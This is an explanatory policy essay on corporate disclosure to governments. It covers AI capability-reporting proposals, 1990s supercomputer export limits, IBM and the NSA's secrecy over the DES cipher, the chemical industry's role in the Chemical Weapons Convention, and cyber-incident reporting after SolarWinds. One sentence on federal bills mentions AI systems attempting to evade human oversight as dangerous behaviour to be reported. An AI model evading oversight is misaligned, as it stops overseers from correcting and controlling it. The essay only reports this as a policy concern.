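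The proposal closest to capability disclosure predates these state laws. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), by Joe O'Brien and co-authors, borrows a method from software security, where researchers privately report a flaw to someone who can fix it. Developers and outside testers would send evidence of dangerous abilities to a government coordinator, which would pass the important reports to the agencies best placed to respond. Some reports would be compulsory and others voluntary. A dangerous ability would be enough to trigger a report, so nobody would have to wait for an accident or argue about whether a model had been deceptive. The coordinator would need enough expertise to recognise an important report and enough staff to avoid a backlog like EPA's unread chemical warnings.

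### Federal bills

Congress had passed none of these proposals when Merken and Scarcella reviewed the subject in mid-September 2026. One bill would have required AI companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Senators were also considering whether to require companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm and let the commerce secretary ask them for evidence of those steps. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before its current term ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce it.

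A federal law could also weaken the existing duties. The Trump administration has asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the creation of a task force to challenge them in court, according to CSIS. If Congress replaced the state laws with a purely voluntary system, American officials would lose the quarterly summaries and the incident reports.

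The states have left room for a federal standard that is at least as strict. California can let developers follow a federal law or guidance document instead of its own incident rules if the federal standard is substantially equivalent or stricter. A developer that opts in violates state law if it then fails to meet the federal standard. Voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a company without action by Congress, but only if California approved the guidance and the company opted in.

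## How computer makers' disclosures shaped export limits and encryption

Officials may receive a disclosure, by law or by invitation, and do nothing with it. A disclosure changes a control (a government restriction on making, selling, exporting or releasing a product) only if four conditions hold:

1. It reaches someone with authority over the control.
2. That person believes it.
3. A legal instrument exists for making the change.
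4. Officials choose to use the instrument.

The chemical warnings that went unread at EPA failed the first condition, and an alarming test result at CAISI could fail the third because CAISI can't block a release. But a disclosure can meet all four conditions and still be incomplete or false, and it can lead a government to loosen controls as well as tighten them.

In the 1990s, American computer makers helped persuade their government to loosen its limits on exporting fast computers. Two decades earlier, IBM had kept an important discovery secret because of its work with the NSA on a cipher.

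### How a computer's specifications decided its legal status

The United States restricted exports of fast computers because of their military uses. In the 1990s the rules ranked computers by composite theoretical performance, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). An exporter calculated this figure from the maker's specifications.

The calculation started with each processor's peak speed and adjusted it for the number of bits the processor handled at once. A 64-bit processor counted in full, and a 32-bit one counted for two-thirds. If several processors shared the same memory, the first counted in full and each of the others for three-quarters. A machine with four 64-bit processors, each capable of 500 million operations per second, therefore had a rating of

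*500 + 0.75 × (3 × 500) = 1,625 MTOPS*.

With six such processors, the rating was 2,375. If the limit was 2,000, only the smaller machine could be exported without a licence, even though a customer might turn it into the larger one by adding two processors.

GAO's *Export Controls* (1998), a report by Congress's auditors, pointed out that buyers could upgrade some machines without the maker's help or knowledge. The agencies GAO asked had no evidence that countries of concern had done this with American computers. GAO also noted that the MTOPS rating measured raw speed, and that a machine could be much slower on a particular task. For comparison, a personal computer with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS.

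A specification sheet therefore disclosed a computer's capability, with immediate legal effect. Makers had little room to lie in it, because customers relied on the same figures and anyone with the formula could repeat the calculation. They had more influence over where the government set the export limit.

### The 1995 study and the 1996 relaxation

At the start of 1993, American rules treated any computer above 195 MTOPS as a supercomputer. The Clinton administration proposed a limit of 2,000 that September, and one of 1,500 took effect the next year. The Commerce and Defense Departments then commissioned a study from Stanford University to help them decide what to do next.

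In *Building on the Basics* (1995), Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart collected information from computer companies about their products and markets to learn whether any export limit could still work. In a follow-up study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy* (1998), Goodman, Wolcott and Patrick Homer set out three premises on which any limit depends: some important military tasks require fast computers, some hostile countries are capable of carrying out those tasks, and the computers have features that make them controllable.

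An export limit has to be high enough to enforce and low enough to cover the computers that matter to national security. The 1995 study concluded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were already too widespread to control, and that those of up to 7,000 MTOPS would be by 1997. It also found that many American national security programmes used computers at about 7,000 MTOPS or at 10,000 and above. On these figures, the government could still set a useful limit between about 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS. As chips improved, the lowest enforceable limit would rise until no useful limit remained.

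President Clinton announced new rules in October 1995, and they took effect in January 1996. They divided the world into four tiers:

- **Tier 1**, mainly Western Europe and Japan, needed no licences.
- **Tier 2**, which included South Korea and most of Latin America, needed them above 10,000 MTOPS.
- **Tier 3**, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, needed them above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 for military buyers or weapons programmes.
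- **Tier 4**, which included Iran and North Korea, could buy almost nothing.

The companies' information easily met the four conditions. The departments in charge of the policy had asked for it, and they accepted the study's conclusions. The president could legally change the limits by regulation without first showing that foreign companies sold comparable machines. His administration also wanted to act. The Commerce Department later described the old policy to GAO as "a relic of the Cold War".

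Scientists at the Energy Department's laboratories had gathered information on how other countries could use fast computers to design nuclear weapons and to improve them without test explosions. The Commerce Department told GAO that policymakers had not received this information before they loosened the export limits.

The relaxation also reduced what the government learned about buyers. In fiscal year 1995 the Commerce Department had approved 395 licences for fast computers and denied one, while exporters withdrew the other applications. Licensing had blocked few sales outright, but officials learned from each application who wanted a computer and why. By 1997 approvals had fallen to 42. Exporters now had to decide for themselves whether a buyer in a tier 3 country was civilian, sometimes without information that only the government had.

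### Sales to Russian weapons laboratories

The new system soon failed in Russia. In 1996 Silicon Graphics sold four computers to the nuclear weapons laboratory at Chelyabinsk-70, and IBM machines went to another at Arzamas-16. The sales became public in early 1997, after Russia's atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, announced that his ministry had American supercomputers. The sellers should have established before shipping that the ministry would receive them.

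GAO reported that 17 computers were illegally sent to one of the laboratories. In July 1998 an IBM subsidiary pleaded guilty to 17 violations of export law and received the maximum fine of $8.5 million. Silicon Graphics pleaded guilty in 2003 and paid a criminal fine of $1 million.

Both laboratories were famous, so the companies had less excuse than an exporter dealing with an obscure Chinese firm. A civilian customer in Russia could have bought many of the same machines without a licence. The sales were illegal because of who the buyers were, which cannot be learned from a machine's specifications.

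In November 1997 Congress restored part of the government's earlier knowledge of the market by requiring exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. Officials had ten days to object, and if they did, the exporter needed a licence. The law also required the department to check every such computer after delivery. The department issued the implementing regulations in February 1998.

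The notice rule allowed officials to compare a buyer's name with intelligence reports before the computer left the country. They let most sales proceed. GAO's *1998 Legislative Mandate for High Performance Computers* counted 938 proposed exports under the rule. By the time of GAO's review, the department had checked 104 of the 390 computers exported in the 1998 fiscal year, or about 27 per cent, and had found no problems.

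These checks established where a computer was but revealed much less about how it was being used. Energy Department laboratory officials told GAO that a user could easily hide a computer's purpose, and that the officials who made the visits had no special training in computers. China allowed no checks before June 1998, when it reportedly agreed to them.

### What the auditors found

In September 1998 GAO criticised the evidence for the relaxation. The Stanford study had no data or analysis to support its claim that the government could not control computers below 7,000 MTOPS. It assumed that some machines would leak to hostile countries and that stopping the leaks would cost too much, but did not estimate the cost. It also did not examine what those countries could do with the computers, although the departments had asked for this. Its principal author told GAO that the government didn't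 collect enough information for that.

One of the new limits required licences for military buyers at 2,000 MTOPS, but there was little reason for this if machines below 4,000 MTOPS were already uncontrollable. GAO asked how the administration had chosen the 2,000 figure and received neither an explanation nor documents.

The Commerce Department replied that fast computers were less important to weapons programmes than GAO thought, and that many military tasks could run on ordinary machines. This is partly right. The Energy Department concluded in June 1998 that a new nuclear state could design a simple bomb on personal computers. But it also found that faster machines could help China considerably, particularly under a ban on nuclear tests, and that India and Pakistan could make better use of them after their recent nuclear tests. The Defense Department said other sources had also informed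 the 1995 decision. GAO examined those sources and found that officials had consistently relied on the Stanford study to explain the change.

GAO didn't show that the new limits were too high. It showed that the government had accepted an important claim without testing it.

### How the limits kept rising

Computer makers continued to warn that ordinary chips would soon exceed the export limits. Their engineers knew how fast the next processors would be months before customers could buy them, so officials who waited for the products would always raise the limits too late. Under Clinton and then George W. Bush, the White House raised the limits five times in two and a half years. The table lists the levels in MTOPS above which exports to tier 3 countries needed a licence. Each date is when the level was announced, except for 1996, which shows when the rules took effect.

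| Date | Military buyers | Civilian buyers |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 6,500 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 12,500 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The export limit for military buyers rose 95-fold in six years. From August 2000, the rules set no separate limit for them, but exporters still could not knowingly supply a weapons programme.

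With the 1997 law, Congress had tried to make such increases harder to justify. GAO's *Computer Export Controls* explains that the president had to report to Congress on the military uses of computers at any new level and assess their effect on national security. But in 2000 GAO said it couldn't judge the case for the July 1999 limits, because the administration had not defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable". The White House was still relying on these two ideas, which GAO had questioned in 1998.

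In 2006 BIS replaced MTOPS with a new measure of computer speed. By then, a buyer could assemble a fast computer from machines that each fell below the export limit. Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, counted a cluster of easily available workstations or personal computers as a high-performance computer.

### Whether the makers' figures were true

Nobody seems to have shown that the makers misstated their computers' speeds, and their forecasts about ordinary chips held up. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop computer, passed 2,000 MTOPS, the threshold at which exporters had to give notice of sales to tier 3 countries. Apple wanted looser export rules, but it also used the existing ones to sell the G4, in a television advertisement that surrounded the computer with tanks and boasted that the government had classified it as a weapon.

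The makers had a weaker case that the government could not keep track of the larger machines. The Stanford study suggested that tracking becomes difficult between 200 units and several thousand. According to GAO, American companies exported 3,638 computers rated between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997, but only 329 rated higher. The 3,638 were probably too many to track closely, but 329 is near the bottom of the study's range. These counts leave out machines sold within the United States.

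The argument about foreign competition was also selective. Export limits would have cost American companies money without protecting anyone if Japanese or European companies had made the same sales instead. But GAO told Congress that American makers had reported no sales lost to foreign rivals in tier 3 countries. Two of the three Japanese competitors said they had sold nothing there, and the third didn't supply usable figures. A German company had made several sales. The threat might have grown later, but the American makers' own answers in 1998 didn't support the argument.

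Officials could check a computer's rating with a calculator, and a forecast about chips by asking several competing makers or by waiting. Checking where the computers went was much harder, because the makers often didn't know. One company told GAO that it sold to foreign dealers, who resold its machines to customers it couldn't identify. Another listed the purpose of several exports as "resale". Silicon Graphics refused to meet with GAO while prosecutors were investigating its Russian sales.

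The makers therefore gave the government accurate information about speed, where their case was strong, and much poorer information about buyers. Officials mistakenly treated the information about speed as if it answered questions about buyers. The limits would probably have risen anyway, since no government could have policed every desktop computer for long, but better evidence might have kept the larger machines under control for a few more years.

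### What IBM's designers knew in 1974

IBM's dealings with the NSA began in the early 1970s, when a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between the bank's cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record a payout message and resend it until the machine was empty. Meanwhile the National Bureau of Standards, the forerunner of NIST, was looking for a cipher to protect the government's unclassified data. IBM submitted its design, and the bureau asked the NSA to help evaluate it. In 1977 the bureau adopted it as the Data Encryption Standard (DES).

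DES scrambles a message in 64-bit blocks, using a secret 56-bit key. Each block goes through 16 rounds of mixing, and in every round eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace a six-bit group with a four-bit one. The bureau published the entire method, including the tables, but IBM didn't explain how it had chosen the numbers in them.

Coppersmith (1994), one of the designers of DES, eventually disclosed in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks* that by 1974 IBM's team had known of an attack that outsiders later called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in chosen places. The secret key affects both messages in a pair the same way, so it cancels out of the difference between them at the input to each S-box, one of the cipher's substitution tables. The attacker can therefore predict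 which differences are likely to come out. A pair whose encrypted versions differ as predicted helps the attacker work out the key.

IBM chose the S-boxes to make those predictions unreliable. Each S-box has 64 possible inputs, which form 32 pairs for any given input difference, and the designers allowed at most eight of those pairs to produce the same output difference. They also arranged the wiring between rounds so that a difference in one S-box would usually spread to several others.

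The best pattern left to an attacker works across two rounds about once in 234 attempts. In the attack that the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir later published, the pattern has to hold across 12 of the 16 rounds, or six times in a row. The number of attempts needed is therefore about

*234⁶ ≈ 1.6 × 10¹⁴*,

or 160 trillion. The attacker would have to persuade a machine containing the secret key to encrypt about that many messages of his choice. Coppersmith considered this infeasible, and nobody has used the attack to break DES in practice.

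### How the discovery became a secret

Coppersmith wrote that IBM kept its design rules private after discussions with the NSA. Publishing them would have revealed an attack that IBM's designers had found and told the government about. The attack worked against many other ciphers, and the United States would have lost an advantage over other countries if it had become public.

Who told whom is less clear. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Unclassified Summary* (1978) gave IBM's explanation that the NSA's tests of the cipher had revealed sensitive information, which the NSA asked the company not to discuss. Coppersmith's account gives IBM more credit. The NSA may already have known about the attack, in which case the NSA mainly learned from IBM's disclosure that a private company knew too.

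The first two conditions were easy to meet because the NSA was already working with IBM and had the expertise to test the attack. The third hardly mattered because IBM was willing to stay quiet without an order, although the government had export rules for cryptography and could order inventors to keep some patent applications secret. Officials may not need legal powers when the company that controls the information agrees to restrict it, but the restriction lasts only until someone else makes the same discovery.

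### The short key and the suspicion of a trap door

IBM's silence made a separate dispute over key length worse. The simplest way to break a cipher is to try every key, and each bit removed from the key halves the number to try. IBM had wanted a 64-bit key and the NSA a 48-bit one, and they compromised on 56 bits. That left about 72 quadrillion possible keys, 1/256 as many as a 64-bit key would have allowed.

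Critics, including the Stanford cryptographers Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie, thought the NSA wanted a key short enough for its computers to find. Many people also suspected that the unexplained S-boxes contained a trap door, a hidden weakness that only the NSA could exploit. In August 1976 the National Bureau of Standards held a workshop on whether anyone could build a machine to search for keys. Most participants thought such a machine would take two to ten years to build, cost $10 million to $12 million, and need between six months and ten years to try every key. One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could try them all in a day.

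A second workshop, in September 1977, concluded that DES was mathematically sound. But some participants objected that they couldn't fully assess a cipher whose designers would not share their criteria.

The Senate committee's staff published a summary of their classified study of DES in April 1978. They found that the NSA had convinced IBM that a shorter key was enough and had indirectly helped to develop the S-boxes. They also found that the NSA had not tampered with the design and that IBM had made all the important decisions. Most of the scientists they consulted thought DES would be more than adequate for at least five to ten years. The committee noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve for transferring money, which the agency would hardly have done if it knew of a trap door that others might find.

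A later account from the NSA suggests that the agency gave more than indirect help. Route Fifty's *NSA reveals its secret* (2011) reported a talk by Dickie George, who had helped to evaluate DES in the 1970s and had since gone through the agency's records. He said the NSA had changed the S-boxes to make them stronger, though he added that notes from different NSA teams didn't always agree. George, Coppersmith and the committee all denied that the agency had weakened the S-boxes, and the cipher's resistance to differential cryptanalysis supports their denials.

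The committee was therefore probably right about the trap door, but it couldn't publish the best evidence. A classified study had cleared an intelligence agency only a few years after Congress exposed serious abuses by such agencies. Sceptics had to trust a summary of the study, which did little to end their suspicion.

### What the secrecy protected and what it cost

Secrecy let American codebreakers keep their advantage in differential cryptanalysis for roughly 15 years. Researchers began using related ideas against other ciphers in 1988, and papers describing the method appeared in 1990 and 1991. Biham and Shamir's *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard* notes that, shortly before the book went to the publisher, Coppersmith revealed that IBM had known of the attack earlier. Nobody outside the government can say how much the advantage was worth, because that depends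 on which foreign ciphers the NSA broke with it.

DES was already protected against the attack, but the designers of other ciphers didn't know they had to defend against it. The Japanese telephone company NTT published a cipher called FEAL in the 1980s, and in 1990 the mathematician Sean Murphy broke a four-round version with 20 chosen messages. FEAL's small number of rounds makes a direct comparison with DES unfair, but its designers would presumably have done better if they had known what IBM knew. The secret was valuable to the NSA because other people's ciphers were weak, but that weakness also exposed anyone who relied on them for honest purposes. Anthropic and OpenAI faced a similar choice in December 2026, when they withheld their methods for finding weaknesses in current cryptography.

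Secrecy may also have left DES weaker. In the early 1990s the Japanese cryptographer Mitsuru Matsui developed another attack, linear cryptanalysis, which needed less data. Coppersmith acknowledged that one of IBM's rules had helped against it but a stronger version would have helped more. If IBM had published its rules in 1977, outsiders would have had 15 years to suggest improvements. But they might not have found this one, and replacing the S-boxes in equipment banks owned would have been expensive. George himself said that the NSA "benefitted greatly" from outsiders' work on DES.

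The trap-door suspicion also did harm by drawing attention to a weakness that probably didn't exist. DES was eventually broken through its short key, a weakness anyone could see. In 1998 Cryptography Research, Advanced Wireless Technologies and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, used a machine they had built to find a DES key in 56 hours (Rambus' *Record Breaking DES Key Search Completed* describes the project). The machine cost less than $250,000 and tested 90 billion keys a second, fast enough to try every possible key in a little over nine days.

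The scientists who predicted that DES would be secure for only five to ten years were right, but the government kept it for more than twenty. George said its evaluators had not expected it to be used for so long and had not provided for a longer key. In a survey of the standard's history, the mathematician Landau wrote that it was used for banks' electronic transfers and civilian satellite communications. Users could strengthen DES by encrypting each message three times. The government chose a replacement in 2001.

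The NSA and IBM had a better case for keeping differential cryptanalysis secret than for allowing the suspicion that the secrecy caused. They could have let a few independent cryptographers examine the design rules in confidence and report whether the rules weakened the cipher. This would have risked a leak, but it would have given the public an opinion from people outside both organisations.

### Why the two disclosures led in opposite directions

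The computer makers wanted a restriction lifted, unlike companies that have asked governments for binding rules. They also had allies in an administration that wanted more exports. IBM had less to gain from publishing its discovery, since it lost few sales by staying silent and the government was about to make its cipher a national standard. In both cases, officials used the information in a way that suited both the companies and themselves. Nobody involved had a strong reason to object, though that doesn't make either decision wrong.

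The NSA understood IBM's discovery at least as well as IBM did, but the officials who set the export limits relied on a study that relied partly on the industry. They could have relied less on the industry by asking the Energy Department's weapons scientists, who worked for the government and did not sell computers.

Mistakes about export limits were also easier to correct than mistakes about encryption. The limits and the Stanford study were public, so GAO could examine the reasoning, and Congress imposed its notice rule less than two years after the limits were relaxed. Outsiders who doubted DES had nothing comparable to examine until 1994, when Coppersmith explained how IBM had chosen the S-boxes, 17 years after the government adopted the cipher.

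## Companies that told the government and asked for rules

The computer makers of the 1990s told officials what their machines could do because they wanted looser rules. Other companies have told a government that their products or networks were dangerous and then asked it to regulate their whole industry. A company can disclose what it likes without a law, but a law also binds its competitors and limits what customers and shareholders can object to.

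### What a company gains from a legal duty

Suppose two companies make the same dangerous product. Disclosing what the product can do costs a company 10 in delays and lost sales. Each disclosure is worth 6 to both companies, because it helps officials prevent an accident that would discredit the industry. If both disclose, each gains 12 and loses 10, so each ends up 2 better off than if both had stayed silent. If only one discloses, it loses 4 and its rival gains 6. Whatever the other company does, each is 4 better off staying silent, so neither discloses. Both would benefit from a law that penalized silence by more than 4.

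The example assumes that officials don't hold silence against a company. If they assumed the worst about a silent rival, as in Grossman's theory, the rival would have its own reason to disclose. A company therefore has the most to gain from a legal duty to disclose when officials don't know what its rivals are hiding.

A legal duty to disclose also gives a company an excuse to do so. Confidentiality agreements usually allow disclosures that the law requires, so the company can tell officials things its customers would rather keep private. Shareholders who complain about lost sales have a weak case against an executive who was obeying the law, which even Friedman expected executives to do.

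A company that expects regulation may want to help write it, or to replace several state laws with one federal law. In June 2026 OpenAI published a blueprint proposing that Congress adopt the common elements of the California, New York and Illinois laws, require testing before release, and override state laws. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) warned that Congress could override working state laws years before the federal system was ready. Khan noted that the blueprint described the override in much more detail than the tests, many of which nobody has yet designed.

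Finally, rules can keep out competitors, and critics of AI companies have made most of this motive.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator serves the industry it supervises instead of the public. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that this was the normal result of regulation, because an industry cares more than anyone else about the rules that govern it.

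In the AI version of this argument, a leading company warns officials that its models are dangerous. The officials can't judge the danger without the company's help, so they require every developer to run the tests that the company already runs. Suppose this costs each developer $10 million a year. Anthropic, whose sales were reportedly running at $65 billion a year in August 2026, would pay about 0.015 per cent of its sales, while a start-up with sales of $100 million would pay 10 per cent. Investors would then lose interest in start-ups, and the company that gave the warning would have fewer rivals.

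The economist Bruce Yandle observed in 1983 that laws against selling alcohol on Sundays suited both Baptists, who disapproved of drinking, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally. An executive can likewise be sincerely afraid of her product and also profit from the rules she asks for, and her sincerity makes her more persuasive than a cynic would be.

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, published an essay that urged AI companies to be open about what they were building, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor who was then President Trump's chief adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a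 Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reported that Clark called the attack perplexing and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas.

Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026) credits Sacks with keeping the June 2026 executive order voluntary, to avoid what he regarded as capture by the biggest laboratories. In August he argued that a regulatory agency would be "a DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences and are notorious for queues. He said models would wait for approval while China's developers faced no such delay.

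Dario Amodei answered that the effect of regulation depends on what it contains. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help smaller ones (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*). Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies with low revenue or training spending, or apply only to the most advanced models.

These exemptions answer the simplest version of the charge. Anthropic has also asked for rules that could hurt it. In June 2026 it proposed a testing system, modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. An extra $10 million in costs is also unlikely to stop a start-up from training a frontier model, because it must already raise enormous sums for computing.

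But even with exemptions, the rules could put smaller companies at a disadvantage. Khan compares the testing and audit requirements in OpenAI's blueprint to a tollbooth that a start-up reaches just as it becomes a serious competitor. She adds that an agency free to revise its own standards is always open to influence from whichever party knows the most. Under the blueprint, CAISI would develop its tests with the companies it would be testing. A rule that started out fair to small companies could become less fair with each revision.

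The charge is a good reason to examine the rules a company proposes, but it doesn't show that the company's warning is false. A careful company would ask for a rule it already follows whether it wanted to stop rivals from free-riding or to burden them, so the request alone is weak evidence of its motives. More useful questions are who would bear the cost, who would be exempt, and whether the company had accepted anything that hurt it.

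### The chemical industry and the weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the production, possession and use of chemical weapons. To enforce it, inspectors have to visit ordinary factories, because many weapons ingredients have peaceful uses. Thiodiglycol, for example, is a solvent in ballpoint pen ink and an ingredient of mustard gas.

American chemical companies had not always favoured such bans. Some successfully lobbied the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons, and the United States did not join it until 1975. According to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, public anger about napalm and Agent Orange during the Vietnam War persuaded companies that military work was bad for their image.

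In 1978 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of US chemical production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment gave three reasons: the companies no longer made chemical weapons and so had no sales to lose, they wanted to shape the treaty instead of having it imposed on them, and they knew that opposing it would look terrible.

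The chemical industry told negotiators how its plants worked and which inspection methods were practical. It also let officials practice inspections at its plants. *Industry, business support CWC*, the Federation of American Scientists' copy of a 1997 White House fact sheet, reports seven full trial inspections. These gave the government evidence it could check, which the computer makers had not provided for their claims about controllability.

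In June 1991 the CMA and its foreign counterparts asked for more inspections than the negotiators had planned. The draft covered plants that made certain dual-use chemicals, and most of those plants were in Western countries. The industry proposed opening every plant in the world that could make weapons or their ingredients to random inspection. This would have spread the burden to foreign competitors and made cheating harder. The negotiators accepted the proposal only in part. The US government had favoured the idea at first but later worried about inspectors visiting sensitive military sites.

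The final treaty sorts chemicals by how useful they are for weapons and how much industry needs them. The Office of Technology Assessment set out the main duties:

| Chemicals | Commercial use | Yearly amount that triggers a report | Notice of a routine inspection | Length of inspection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons and their closest ingredients | Little or none | 100 grams | 24 hours | Set for each site |
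| Schedule 2: other important ingredients | Low to moderate | 1 kilogram to 1 tonne | 48 hours | Up to 96 hours |
| Schedule 3: older weapons and more distant ingredients | High | 30 tonnes | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |
| Other organic chemicals | High | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 120 hours | Up to 24 hours |

Companies also lost some customers, because three years after the treaty took effect, its members had to stop trading Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that had not joined. The ban gave American companies a reason to want ratification, since the United States would otherwise be one of those countries. The CMA estimated that staying out would put $500 million to $600 million of trade a year at risk. That was a small amount for an industry that exported more than $60 billion a year, but it was enough to interest shareholders.

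In return, the industry protected its manufacturing secrets. A plant could negotiate where inspectors would go and what they would see. If inspectors came because another country suspected a violation, American officials would limit them to what was relevant to the accusation, an arrangement called "managed access".

Opponents doubted that this would work. At a hearing on 15 April 1997, recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Kathleen Bailey of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory described a mock inspection of a rocket-propellant plant. Her side had used samples taken outside the building to work out what was in the propellant and much about how the plant made it, all of which was classified. William Reinsch of the Commerce Department replied that escorts would control the use of the equipment and keep inspectors away from secrets.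 Bailey's example was a strong objection to this, because the samplers had not needed to go inside. Congress later reduced the danger by forbidding inspectors to send samples abroad for analysis.

The committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, also raised the charge of capture. He quoted the former defence secretary Donald Rumsfeld, who had said that big companies' skill in dealing with bureaucracies was "a sort of barrier to entry" for smaller ones. There was some evidence for this. In early 1993 the government invited 2,400 companies to seminars on the treaty, and only 110 took part. The CMA's members knew the rules well because they had helped to write them, while many small companies didn't know the rules applied to them.

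The costs, however, fell mainly on large companies. By 1997 the government expected about 2,000 plants to have duties under the treaty. More than 90 per cent would only have to fill in a short annual form, without naming their chemicals. Oil refineries, plastics makers and breweries were exempt. About 200 plants faced both reports and inspections, and the CMA's president, Frederick Webber, testified that most of them belonged to his members. The association was therefore probably not trying to burden its smaller rivals.

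The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* suggested another motive for the industry's support, the prospect of selling more dangerous chemicals to countries such as Iran. Webber told the senators such claims were outrageous. Reinsch said the treaty would not require the United States to loosen its export controls on Iran, even if Iran joined. The industry's concern for its reputation and existing trade explains its support well enough.

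The Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26 on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect. Years earlier, the industry had met the first two of the four conditions for a disclosure to change a control, since negotiators had heard its evidence and accepted much of it. The legal instrument came late. A treaty binds governments, so Congress also had to pass a law binding companies, which it did in October 1998. The Commerce Department's regulations followed in December 1999, 21 years after the CMA first supported a ban.

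### FireEye and the duty to report cyberattacks

On 8 December 2020 the security company FireEye announced that hackers had broken into its network and stolen the tools it used to test its clients' defences. The incident report was embarrassing for a company that sold protection from hackers, and its shares fell by about 13 per cent the next day.

FireEye's investigators traced the break-in to a tampered update of Orion, a network management program from the Texas company SolarWinds, and published their finding on 13 December. About 18,000 customers had installed the update, and the hackers had used it to get into at least nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They had been inside some of these networks for months, and the agencies responsible for catching them had not noticed. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

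No general federal law required a hacked company to tell the government. FireEye's disclosure let every other victim look for the same intruders, but other companies that found them could keep quiet and avoid embarrassment. FireEye fared better after disclosing than the two companies in the example, because its shares more than recovered within two weeks. Customers were impressed that it had found what everyone else had missed, but a hospital or pipeline operator that disclosed a break-in could not expect the same benefit.

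At a Senate Intelligence Committee hearing on 23 February 2021, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, asked Congress to require companies to notify the government of cyberattacks. FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, favoured confidential reports to a government agency, with protection from lawsuits, so that companies could report an attack before they knew all the details. Confidentiality would also help companies like his, which often find hackers in a client's network but can't tell anyone without the client's permission.

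Amazon declined to testify, although the hackers had used its cloud servers. The company said that it didn't use SolarWinds' software and had briefed officials privately. Senators from both parties criticised its absence, and some mentioned compelling it to testify, but they took little further action. The companies that attended had to answer hours of public questions about their failures, while Amazon mainly suffered some bad publicity. Voluntary disclosure can therefore leave the more open companies at a disadvantage.

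The executives also had commercial reasons to want a law. Microsoft and FireEye sold security services, and companies that must report attacks are likely to spend more on detecting them. Much of the cost would fall on hospitals, utilities and manufacturers that had not asked for the duty. But a general duty would also apply to Microsoft, and it could exempt small organisations without defeating its purpose. The charge of regulatory capture is therefore weaker here than the charge that the executives wanted to sell more security services.

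In May 2021 criminals forced Colonial Pipeline to shut down the main fuel pipeline to the East Coast, and the company paid them a ransom. SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026) names this attack and SolarWinds as the events that moved Congress from voluntary to compulsory reporting. A Senate bill of July 2021 would have given companies 24 hours to report a break-in, but industry groups wanted a longer deadline and got one.

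President Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) on 15 March 2022. Organisations that run critical infrastructure will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it has happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours. If an organisation doesn't report, CISA can issue a subpoena and ask the Justice Department to enforce it. The law keeps reports out of public records and stops plaintiffs from using them as evidence, much as Mandia had wanted.

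More than four years later, the duty had still not begun because it depends on an unfinished rule defining who must report and what counts as a serious incident. CISA proposed a rule in April 2024 and estimated it would cover about 316,000 organisations, though most small businesses would be exempt. Many commenters asked for a narrower rule that fitted better with other reporting laws. CISA missed its October 2025 legal deadline, and The Record's *CISA official says CIRCIA cyber reporting update is 'weeks' away* reported that officials planned changes after a backlash from industry. A lapse in the department's funding then delayed meetings with companies, according to Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026).

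The final rule went to the White House for review on 1 October 2026. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, by the law firm Wiley, told companies they could still request meetings there about deadlines, overlapping duties and the number of organisations covered. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 10 November the rule was still pending and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA. CISA had just introduced a more detailed form, which other organisations could use voluntarily.

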